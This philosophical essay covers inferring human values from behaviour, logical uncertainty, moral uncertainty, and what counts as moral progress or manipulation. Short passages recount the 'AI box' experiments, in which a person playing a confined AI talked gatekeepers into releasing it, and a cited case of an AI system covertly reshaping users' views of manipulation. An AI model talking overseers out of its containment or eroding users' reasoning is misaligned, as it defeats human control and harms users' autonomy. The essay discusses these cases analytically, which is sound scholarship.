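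The agreement has limits. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. Shared assumptions may be enough to rule out the possibility that Denny hates everything he seems to love, but they are less likely to settle whether his indifference to distant strangers is a bias.

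Evidence from inside the brain might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against a different Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet, which fits two sets of values that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the tens.

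If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet when the chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet when the chance is below a half. This would work only if the parts of the program did what their labels suggested, and the parts of a brain have no labels. In a forum exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off it. Such a rule would include assumptions about what counts as a bias. These might be easier to accept than the assumptions we need when we look at behaviour alone, because they could be about small mechanisms rather than a whole person.

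The most familiar evidence is what people say about themselves. Someone who says she would be exercising if she were more rational is telling us that she considers her evening in front of the television a mistake. Armstrong responded that a statement is more behaviour, and the observer has to decide whether it is true. A person's policy already includes everything she would say, so the theorem covers it. An observer can learn a great deal from regret by assuming that it usually marks a real mistake, a reasonable assumption that people rely on every day. But a person's regrets can conflict, as when Denny regrets the piano while visiting a clinic and the donation while passing the piano shop.

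An interviewer also has to choose which comparisons to ask about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that this choice requires some theory of what values are, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or a kind lie, but he would think of that question only if he already understood what integrity was.

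### Work since 2025

Recent research on inferring preferences has mostly asked how much an observer can learn after making an assumption about the planner. Even generous assumptions leave some ambiguity. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if a person follows a known and nearly optimal decision rule, adding a reward for entering a situation and cancelling it when the person leaves does not change the person's behaviour, so an observer cannot tell whether that reward is present. This ambiguity is much smaller than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Observers can partly overcome it by watching people in varied surroundings, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that with enough variety, the inferred rewards carry over to new settings.

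The results are much worse if the assumption about the planner is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) discusses a standard model in which people choose better actions more often but not always. With a suitable reward function, this model can fit any behaviour that gives every action some chance. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is true, and if the model is false, the reward function may not be the person's own.

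Real people are also still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a learner's average loss from her mistakes shrinks toward zero. In general, the observer can discover which action the learner most prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. The observer can recover more of her rewards by assuming the standard model of noisy choice, but that model is exactly right only for someone who already knows the precise value of every action.

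Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accepted that behaviour alone is not enough to infer goals, so they trained a system on examples that paired behaviour with the goals behind it. The system learned to infer goals even from very poor performances of simulated robot tasks, without any theory of why they were poor. The method depends on having examples with known goals, and on people later making the same kinds of mistake as in the examples. Researchers can create examples with known goals by telling someone which object to pick up, but nobody can supply a set of moral decisions labelled with what each person truly valued.

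An observer who can't identify the right reward function could act cautiously instead. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the evidence. This is sensible if the evidence has already narrowed the set of possible reward functions. If that set includes both a reward function and its negative, every gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so the rule doesn't favour any particular choice.

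The method closest to Denny's case comes from robotics. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations, works out which features they left unclear, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. The method assumes that the person's values stayed the same and that she acted less rationally on features she wasn't paying attention to. If Denny visited the charity and then gave it his money, an observer who reasoned like the robot would conclude that he had valued the lives all along, while someone who assumed that the visit had overwhelmed him would conclude that he had really wanted the piano.

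## Moral uncertainty as uncertainty about a calculation

Denny's friends can't tell whether he values the lives more than the piano, and Denny may not know either. He might say he is 70% sure that buying the piano would be all right. If morality is a fixed computation, the 70% is his confidence about what the computation outputs, much as someone might be 70% sure of the answer to a sum she hasn't finished. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things already known.

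### A distant digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might not know the output because the program's input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and we can't work out how the coin landed by thinking. Or the program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which we could work out by thinking alone but haven't.

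Someone who had to bet on whether that digit is a 7, with no time to calculate it, would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten. The standard laws of probability don't allow this, because they require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a truth of arithmetic, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly rational person must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires her to be certain that it isn't.

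The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker can offer such bets just by knowing a logical fact that his customer doesn't, so to be safe she would have to know every logical truth. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that, to follow the theory fully, a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in 1967. One response is to require B to be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't tell a person what to believe before there is a proof.

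The theory that morality is a computation has the same problem. If "right" refers to a logical constant, then by the standard laws of probability a rational person who knew the specification would be certain of every moral truth that followed from it. If Denny knew his specification, he couldn't be 70% sure of any of them. He doesn't know it, and that part of his uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about his brain. The rest is uncertainty about what the specification implies, which needs a different account of probability.

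### A market in statements

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at Yudkowsky's institute, based their account on a market. For each statement in a formal language, traders buy and sell shares worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one, and the reasoner has to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

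Roughly, prices count as good if no trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. Polynomial time is a standard boundary between calculations that stay manageable as the problem grows and those that soon become impractical.

For example, suppose the market prices every statement of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share for each digit. She collects 50 cents every time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so she makes an average of 40 cents a share as long as she continues. The only way to stop her is to lower the price to about 10 cents. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits, no trader can profit from that price, and the price stays there until someone calculates the digit.

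The paper proves that a computer can set prices like these. For any one trader, there are prices at which she would choose not to trade. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single "supertrader", and each day it finds prices at which the supertrader has no trade worth making. The resulting prices have many other good properties. For example, if two statements can't both be true, the algorithm learns to keep their combined price to at most a dollar, even before it can tell which is false. It also learns to treat its future prices as more reliable than its present ones.

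*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this work the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and explains how it handles statements that nobody can prove or refute. If shares paid out only on proof, such a statement and its negation would both be worthless, and prices would reflect whether a statement can be proved, not whether it is true. The algorithm instead considers every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The prices of a statement and its negation can then add up to a dollar even if neither is ever proved.

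The method is impractical because it wastes computing power, its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it gives no guidance on what to think about next. The wider problem is also still open. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to all the statements of arithmetic yield probabilities that cannot be defined in arithmetic, and so cannot be computed. In a weaker framework, the probabilities are definable but still not computable. Logical induction avoids this problem by computing only provisional probabilities, which it revises each day without ever finishing.

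The work is relevant to moral uncertainty because it shows that someone can reasonably be 70% sure of a calculation's result and can improve that estimate by thinking. A person can be morally uncertain without running such a market.

### Whether to think first

Suppose Nora has found her late brother's diary and wonders whether to read it. She is 0.7 confident that her morality permits this and 0.3 confident that it forbids it. If reading the diary is permitted, it is worth +1 to her. If it is forbidden, it is a serious betrayal, worth −10. Leaving the diary shut is worth 0 either way. The expected value of reading it now is

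0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

so she should leave it shut, even though she thinks that reading it is probably all right.

She could also think about it first. If her reflection were certain to reach the right answer, she would have a 0.7 chance of reading the diary and gaining 1, and a 0.3 chance of leaving it shut and losing nothing, for an expected value of 0.7. Now suppose that her reflection is right only 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The chance that she correctly concludes that reading is permitted is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the chance that she wrongly concludes this is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If she reads the diary whenever she concludes that she may, the expected value is 0.63 × 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.33.

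With reflection that is right 80% of the time, the same sum comes to 0.56 − 0.60 = −0.04. Even if Nora concluded that she may read the diary, she would be only about 90% sure, and with these stakes she needs to be about 91% sure, so she would do better to leave it shut. Because she would leave it shut whatever she concluded, the reflection is worth nothing. It would have to be right more than about 81% of the time to be worth anything.

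| How Nora reflects | Chance that she reads the diary | Value of reflecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, twice, with independent errors | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The last row shows that reflecting twice can help even when reflecting once does not. If Nora thinks the question through twice, makes independent errors, and reads the diary only if she concludes both times that she may, she does about as well as she would with a single reflection that is right 90% of the time. But if her second attempt repeats the biases of her first, it adds nothing, as with the hundred calculators that share a chip.

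These values are also the most that Nora should be willing to give up for reflection, in time or anything else. This is how the theory can allow for Savage's cost of thinking. To use these values, she has to know roughly how reliable her reflection is.

### The sealed coin

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* gives the contrived example of an agent that values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if he didn't. Such an agent would have a reason to study political history, because it could learn from the evidence how much eating cake is worth.

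Arbital then changes the example so that no evidence is available. Someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and destroys the box with explosives. If the coin landed heads, the agent's true values are U1, and if tails, U2. An agent that thinks it can never learn how the coin landed will act from then on as if it were certain of a single set of values:

0.5 · U1 + 0.5 · U2

Arbital concludes that moral uncertainty works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. If Nora could never learn more about the diary, she would behave exactly like someone who was certain that reading it was wrong and worth −2.3. Reflection, which was worth 0.7 at best, would be worth zero.

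Unlike with the sealed coin, somebody can in principle always find out more about the output of a computation by carrying it out. This gives the computational theory an advantage over views on which moral facts might be permanently unknowable. In practice, the advantage depends on whether Nora can carry out the computation, or at least get closer to its result. If she cannot learn anything about the output by thinking, she is no better off than the agent with the coin.

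### Comparing the stakes

Nora's decision also depends on the figures +1 and −10, and it isn't obvious where she could get them. Philosophers have studied this problem without assuming that morality is a computation. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

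MacAskill and colleagues represent Alice as dividing her confidence among several moral theories. Each theory rates her options by their "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing them. By default, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, Alice multiplies each theory's rating by her confidence in that theory and adds the results. Nora's −2.3 came from the same calculation, using one theory that permits reading the diary and another that forbids it.

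But a theory's ratings may have no natural unit or zero point, like temperatures, which we can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If a set of ratings CW represents such a theory, then so does *k* · CW + *c*, for any positive *k* and any *c*. Changing *c* doesn't affect the decision, since it adds the same amount to every option, but changing *k* can reverse it. On the theory that forbids reading the diary, the rating for reading it could just as well be −1 as −10, and then reading it would have an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Nora should read the diary if the stakes are less than about 2.3 times as high on the strict theory as on the permissive one, but neither theory determines how the stakes compare.

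When theories share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues depart from their default. One of their proposals, variance voting, rescales the theories so that each one's ratings have the same spread. If Nora applied it to just her two options, the stakes would be equal under each theory, and she would read the diary.

The computational theory can sometimes offer Nora something better, because she is asking about one computation with two possible results. If the computation determines how wrong things are, as well as whether they are wrong, it also determines how the stakes compare. This helps most when the two results agree about nearly everything else. Suppose breaking a promise to a friend is equally bad under both results. Nora can then use a broken promise as her unit and ask how many broken promises would be as bad as reading the diary, if reading it were wrong.

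It helps less if the possibilities are far apart, for example if only people's welfare matters on one and only their rights on the other. They may then share no judgment that could serve as a unit. Nora also has to decide before she has finished the calculation, and she can't just average the exchange rates she thinks possible, because the result can depend on which theory's units she uses. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the strict theory's stakes are ten times as high as the permissive theory's and that they are a tenth as high. If she measures in the permissive theory's units, the strict theory's stakes are on average 5.05 times as high, and reading the diary is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 5.05 = −0.815, so she should leave it shut. If she measures in the strict theory's units, the permissive theory's stakes are on average 5.05 times as high, and reading the diary is worth 0.7 × 5.05 −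 0.3 = +3.235, so she should read it.

The computational theory therefore makes it more plausible that a correct exchange rate exists, but doesn't give Nora a way to find it in time. Arbital's cake-eater doesn't have this problem, but only because its designer gave both values in euros.

### Arguments without a proof check

A market in mathematical statements can work because proofs and calculations eventually show which shares were worth buying. Wei Dai, a writer with a background in cryptography, argued in *Morality Isn’t Logical* (2012), a reply to Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged*, that ethics has no similar way to settle questions. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step and, if their system is consistent, accept the conclusion without worrying that someone will prove the opposite. In ethics, people constantly overturn one argument with another.

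One of Dai's examples is about suffering on a large scale. To put figures on it, suppose a woman would give $100 to help one injured stranger. When a disaster injures a million people, she can multiply and conclude that she should give everything she has. But if she would give $100 to the disaster appeal, she can also divide and conclude that each victim is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so she needn't help the stranger. Both calculations are correct, so she can't use arithmetic to decide which feeling to start from.

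Dai thought that moral reasoning might be a random walk, in which people drift from one conclusion to another depending on which arguments they happen to hear. If so, Nora's 0.7 is only the chance that she will end up thinking she may read the diary. It would make no sense to say that her reflection is right 90% of the time, because there would be nothing for it to be right about. Dai agreed that we can describe a person's moral thinking as an algorithm, but we can describe her literary criticism that way too, and we don't conclude from this that literary criticism is logic.

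One reader replied that people do give valid proofs in ethics, such as "every lie is wrong, and this is a lie, so this is wrong." Another answered that people reject the premise when they dislike the conclusion, for example if the lie would keep nuclear launch codes from a terrorist. So we can check the steps of a moral argument, but we have no settled premises to start from.

Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, compared moral thinkers to the ancient Greek followers of Pythagoras. The Pythagoreans had no strict definition of a number, and they split into hostile camps over whether irrational numbers existed. Later mathematicians made their ideas precise and settled the dispute, though someone watching the Pythagoreans argue might have decided that nobody could reason carefully about numbers. Bensinger argued that fairness and harm could likewise have precise versions close to what people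 already mean, and that people arguing badly about them now is no evidence against this.

Dai replied that it might be impossible to reason carefully about morality, and that nobody currently knows how. People looking for the correct theory of rational decisions can at least expect it to be simple, which would help them recognize it, but human values are probably complicated. Bensinger agreed that they are complex. He described the number line as one of the simplest structures people can conceive of and human preference as one of the most complex they have met, and used this difference to explain why ethics has progressed more slowly than mathematics. The difference is also a reason to doubt that ethics will develop as mathematics has.

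Yudkowsky conceded that he had not written out morality's specification, though he held that it has one. Dai asked what procedure turns moral arguments and people's unstated reasons for acting into a final set of values, and nobody in the discussion supplied one.

Dai's objection leaves open whether Nora's computation has an output, but it casts doubt on her figures. Someone who often gives a digit a 10% chance of being a 7 can later calculate those digits and count how many were 7s. Nora can't count how many of the moral claims she was 70% sure of were true, so she can't measure whether her reflection is right 90% of the time or 80%, and whether she should read the diary depends on which it is.

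Mistakes in ethics are also hard to expose. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai recalls testing, as an intern, a random number generator that a colleague had designed for a product. Dai soon found a way to predict its output, and the colleague abandoned it. Such "clean attacks" are rare in philosophy. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a strange consequence, which its defender can accept.

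### Whether there is a plan to carry out

There is no doubt about which calculation gives the digit of pi. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith suspects that people who treat uncertainty about their values as logical uncertainty assume that they, too, are already committed to a definite way of working out their values, and that only the result is unknown.

Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a plan. Few have an explicit one, so it would have to be implicit in their habits of thought. If we specify Nora's situation completely, including the books she reads and how long she has, there is a fact about what she would conclude. But she might conclude something else in a slightly different situation. Somebody would have to decide which of these conclusions carry out her plan and which are noise or mistakes, and Carlsmith calls this "a very substantive interpretative step".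 This is Chappell's question about Bob, Sally and the bomb, applied to how people reflect instead of how they act. Asking Nora which situation best represents her plan may not settle it, because her answer could vary with the situation too.

If Nora has no such plan, it is less clear what she is uncertain about. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can say that she is uncertain about those facts. For people who reject realism, *Value uncertainty* separates several questions she could be asking: what she values now, what she would value if she knew more, what she will value in the future, and what an idealized version of her would value. The answers can differ. Nora may grow callous and read the diary without hesitation in ten years, but that would not be evidence that an idealized Nora would approve. The computational theory is about the last question,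 which is the only one that requires a plan.

*Value uncertainty* also describes a conflict between values that people can mistake for uncertainty. Dana values both people's welfare and absolute respect for their rights, and these values conflict. She may try to work out which one she really holds, although she holds both. Some anti-realists expect careful reflection to leave many people in a similar position. These people would understand all the coherent moral views, find several defensible, and discover nothing in themselves that picked one out. They would then have to commit to a view or leave the matter undecided. Carlsmith similarly concludes that people can't always defer to their idealized selves and must partly create their own values.

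Nora might be in this position. Her 0.7 and 0.3 might be the weights she gives to two values she has, such as her wish to understand her brother and her respect for his privacy. If she combined them in the same way, reading the diary would still come to −2.3, and she would still leave it shut today. But perfect reflection would no longer be worth 0.7, because there would be no hidden answer to find. She can't easily tell which position she is in, because if she thinks for a month and changes her mind, she may have come closer to what her morality implies, or she may only have given one of her values more weight.

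## Which changes of mind count as moral progress

Societies change their minds too, and as with Nora, it can be hard to tell whether they have learned something or only drifted. Most people today think the abolition of slavery was moral progress, but they grew up after it, and people who grew up with slavery might have called abolition a decline.

### Drift that looks like progress

Yudkowsky discussed this problem in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), a follow-up to a dialogue between two invented characters. Obert believes in moral progress and points to democracy, free speech and the end of slavery. Subhan answers that if we measure progress only by how far each period was from our own values, a random walk will look like progress too.

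Suppose a society's attitude to some moral question is a number, and each century a coin toss moves it up or down by one. Nine tosses might give this history:

| Century | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Distance from century 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A historian in century 9 sees the distance from her own attitudes fall from 5 to 0 over seven centuries, with one brief setback, and might call this moral progress. A historian in century 2 also saw steady progress, as attitudes rose from 0 to her own 2. By her standards, the next seven centuries were mostly decline. Other series of tosses tend to give the same impression of progress toward the present. On average, the squared distance between two points on such a walk equals the number of tosses between them, so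 attitudes from nine centuries ago are typically about three units from today's, and those from four centuries ago about two.

Yudkowsky replies, in part, that people don't think of themselves as the peak of morality. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, so he can imagine a future civilization that considers them people and condemns us for not freezing the bodies of those that died in captivity. Someone who measured progress only by closeness to her own views couldn't expect anyone to surpass her, so people evidently mean something else by "progress". Yudkowsky concedes this doesn't prove that any progress has happened, because people may be mistaken about what caused past changes.

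Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied to a similar objection in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. By progress he means changes that the reader herself considers improvements, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not just any change that happens over time. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what a version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He expects most readers to feel that the growing acceptance of homosexuality was more than a random change, and he has no argument for readers who don't.

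Karnofsky's reply separates progress from the passing of time, since a person can approve of some recent changes and deplore others. Someone who welcomes the spread of civil rights may be horrified by factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. But his reply gives little reason to expect more progress. The historian in century 9 sincerely approves of the changes that led to her attitudes, but she is judging them by those same attitudes, so she should not conclude that the next toss will also go well.

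Some philosophers think that moral truth best explains the spread of liberal values in recent centuries. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, cites Michael Huemer, who argues from this trend that objective moral facts exist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists several other explanations. The trend may be an accident that would have gone differently if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit industrial economies. Or countries may copy one another to make trade easier and war less likely. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that prohibited plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely, but political pressure started the change.

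Historians could at least test whether values move in a consistent direction. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) represents a culture's values as 26 numbers between −1 and +1. If these values move at random, trends should be temporary and cultures should not tend to stay near any particular value. If societies slowly approach moral truth, they should tend to move toward certain values and stay near them. For example, if the correct value on some question is +0.8, a culture that starts at −0.6 should tend to move toward +0.8, with some reversals. Schwitzgebel proposes a survey of many cultures over centuries or millennia, and admits that it would be difficult to do well.

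Even a clear result would not show that moral truth is pulling values in one direction, since an economic system could do so just as easily. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people try not to return to views their society has rejected, so values could move in an arbitrary direction and still rarely turn back.

A change of mind has to be in the right direction to count as moral progress, and naming a particular good, such as helping others or democracy, doesn't adequately define that direction. Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that progress means people helping one another more. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought that if everyone lived for others all the time, life would be like ants following each other around in a circle. If progress meant more helping, this would be the most moral life possible by definition, yet we can sensibly ask whether it would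 be good. Defining progress as more democracy has a further problem, because it doesn't explain how people first came to value democracy when nobody had before.

One reader answered that the first democrats may have stumbled on democracy and then recognized that it was good. This seems promising, because people could find new ideals by chance and use something they already have to judge which to keep. Yudkowsky's theory needs an account of what that something is.

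### Mary's starting point

In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Toby Ord asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how to interpret a change in a person's preferences. Ord let Q_P stand for the question a person P is asking when she asks what she should do, so that "I should do this" means "this answers Q_P". If P's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she wrong at one of the two times?

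Yudkowsky replied that Q_P is a starting state that also specifies how it changes. He called the result of extrapolating that state EV_Q_P, where "EV" stands for extrapolated volition. Evolution and culture caused Q_P, but they don't justify anyone's moral judgments. When P defends a judgment, she appeals to Q_P itself, for example by pointing out that an act would hurt somebody.

Mary values only her own pleasure but could be argued out of this view. Ord saw two candidates for the question she is asking when she asks what she should do: "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?" and "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?" Each has an awkward consequence. If it is the first, an argument that persuades her to spend an evening helping a neighbour may lead her away from what she should do. If it is the second, she has been asking all her life about something she never cared about.

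Yudkowsky avoided the choice by including both the selfish question and Mary's responsiveness to the arguments in Q_Mary. The question about everyone's pleasure could then be EV_Q_Mary.

On this account, P makes moral progress when something already contained in Q_P or EV_Q_P leads her to change her preferences. An unwanted force that changes them, such as a machine that reprograms her brain, harms her.

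The definition answers Subhan because whether a change counts as progress depends on its starting point and its cause, not on its distance from present opinion. Suppose two people both move from 0 to 1 on the scale in the table. One moves because a coin came up heads, and the other because she heard an argument she was already disposed to accept. Only the second has made progress. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), similarly deny that a change for the better is moral progress in any significant sense if it happened by chance, with no contribution from human action or motivation.

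The definition is harder to apply to history because Q_P belongs to one person. Most people who now condemn slavery grew up condemning it, so they never changed their minds about it. To call abolition progress in Yudkowsky's sense, we have to claim that the slave owners of ancient Athens would have come to condemn slavery from their own starting points if they had heard the right arguments. Yudkowsky thinks that the ancient Greeks shared our moral frame of reference. He may be right, but we can't test this by putting the arguments to an ancient Athenian.

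### When every step looks right

Ord then raised a puzzle. Suppose P at stage 1 approves of her stage 2 self, and at stage 2 approves of her stage 3 self, but at stage 1 would reject her stage 3 self. Ord asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?"

For example, suppose Eleanor inherits a plantation in 1780. She thinks slavery is natural but whipping is regrettable, so she would approve of a version of herself who forbade whipping. That version, who no longer rules by fear and has begun to listen to the people she owns, would approve of a version who freed them. But the Eleanor of 1780 would be appalled to learn that she was going to free them.

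Yudkowsky answered, "That's progress", and added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization. Eleanor's chain of approvals doesn't justify that verdict, though most readers, who already oppose slavery, will agree with it. Suppose that at every stage she approves of any change of one unit on the scale and rejects any change of two. At 0 she would reject 2, but she would approve of moving to 1, and from there to 2. By the same rule she would also approve of moving to −1, and from there to −2. A prison guard who accepts slightly rougher treatment of prisoners each month could come to accept torture, with each version of him approving of the next.

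Yudkowsky can distinguish the two cases by asking how each step happened. Eleanor learned what slavery was like for the people she owned, and her dislike of whipping suggests she was already disposed to care about that. The guard only got used to his work, and he would probably not have accepted habit as a good reason to change his mind. On this reading, Eleanor in 1780 can be horrified by the views she will eventually hold without objecting to how she will come to hold them.

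The reading is less helpful if someone's standards for changing her mind also change. Yudkowsky allows for moral arguments that change what people count as a moral argument. Suppose an argument convinces Mary to trust strong feelings over reasons, and she then takes a drug that fills her with love for everyone. She would have refused the drug before she heard the argument, but she reached the standard that permits it from her starting point. Yudkowsky's definition seems to imply that taking the drug was progress.

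*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a more sinister case, in which an AI system changes its users' views about what manipulation is. The users may come to see covert influence and tricks that bypass their reason as legitimate persuasion, and so approve of what the system does to them. Yudkowsky could reply that the process went wrong at its first step, because the users' original standards prohibited covert influence. But someone would have to remember or reconstruct those standards, which the users no longer hold.

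### Facts, novels and bliss machines

The definition also requires a way to tell which influences work through a person's starting point. A pill that makes people want to murder works through something in their brains too, so Q_P can't include every way a brain can change. Yudkowsky said he approves of being changed by a new fact and disapproves of being changed by a drug. Ord had suggested asking what someone would want after hearing all the relevant arguments, but Yudkowsky objected that deciding which arguments are "relevant" already requires a distinction between approved and unapproved influences. He accepted that his own openness to facts is a moral judgment, and that some religious fundamentalists may value never changing at all.

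A speaker who can choose among a vast number of true statements can steer a listener without lying. Yudkowsky agreed with a reader that he would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only facts, though he said there are also AIs he would trust to give him drugs. He thinks people have to worry about this kind of steering from a superintelligent machine, but not much from one another. In ordinary life, he thinks, anyone who tells you a true fact that affects your morality is helping you.

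Another reader thought that even a human could be too persuasive, citing Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Two people let him out despite having been determined to refuse. They would have considered this a serious moral failure beforehand, but presumably thought afterwards that they had done the right thing. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge whether he gave them good reasons.

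In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses a test that might separate insight from what he calls "mind-hacking". Persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Alfred stopped caring about his puppy's happiness when he learned that it was a robot, but he would not have stopped on learning that it was brown, so the test treats the fact that it was a robot as a legitimate influence. An imaginary pattern of pixels that can convince any viewer of anything would be suspect, because it could have made Alfred worship the puppy or smash it. The murder pill is suspect too, if a chemist could have made a similar pill for any other desire.

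Some influences that few people object to also look suspect under this test. Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their hometowns and families, and would have become just as attached to others if they had grown up elsewhere. Antidepressants also change people without giving them reasons, but when one allows a depressed man to care about his children again, his family is unlikely to think that his concern isn't really his.

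Other influences pass the test and still seem worrying. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors, and it changes readers because of its content. She may now regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling vision of life.

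Denny, who would have given up the piano if he had seen the charity's work, is a similar case. The charity's clinic and the novel would both change a person's mind by making something vivid. Someone who welcomes Denny's visit to the clinic but fears the novel may be judging each influence by the view it leads to. That would be circular, because the reason for sorting influences was to find out which changes of mind are improvements.

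In another of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in bliss-inducing machines come to regard that time as the highest good. The machines give their brains a very strong reward of the same kind they get from travel, good food or romantic love. If a machine could attach the same bliss to counting bricks, and its users came to value counting bricks above everything else, the test would make their change of mind suspect. But whom people fall in love with also depends on whom they happen to meet.

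The usual reason to distrust a method that can convince people of anything is that it works whether or not the claims are true. Carlsmith notes that this reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to value. Yudkowsky can reply that there is a truth about what a person should value, which is whatever their computation outputs. But to use this reply, we would need to know which changes of mind bring someone closer to that output, which the test was supposed to determine.

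*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, and contrasts it with persuasion by reasons and evidence. Deliberately showing Alfred the pixels is clearly manipulation by this definition. The novel is harder to classify, because a story can give reasons and stir feelings in the same sentence. Some illegitimate changes also don't involve manipulation. An accidental blow to the head might alter someone's values, and we wouldn't call that progress even though nobody manipulated her.

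*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for deciding whether a conversation with an AI has distorted a user's values. A change in her values isn't distortion if the AI helps her discover values she already held but hadn't fully examined, or if it corrects a factual mistake and her values adjust naturally. Both cases fit Yudkowsky's definition well. If she comes away with a new value, raters have to judge whether she learned something or adopted the value inappropriately, by looking for signs that she kept a critical distance and formed her own conclusions.

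This focuses on how the person receives the message rather than on its content, which seems an improvement. The altruist is in a better position if she reads the novel slowly, questions it and can put it down than if a cult reads it to her every night. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people work toward values they can't yet fully grasp, as when someone keeps going to the opera because she suspects she is missing something. The opera-goer can stop at any time, unlike someone who has swallowed a pill. But children don't choose their upbringing, and a person halfway through indoctrination may no longer want to stop.

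We could instead ask the person afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes, as one requirement for AI systems that interact with people, that at a chosen later time the user should still support the course her life has taken and not prefer a readily available alternative. Like the historian in century 9, she would judge the whole path from its end. This test would detect a cult whose members come to regret joining it, but not the murder pill or the novel, because the people they change have no regrets.

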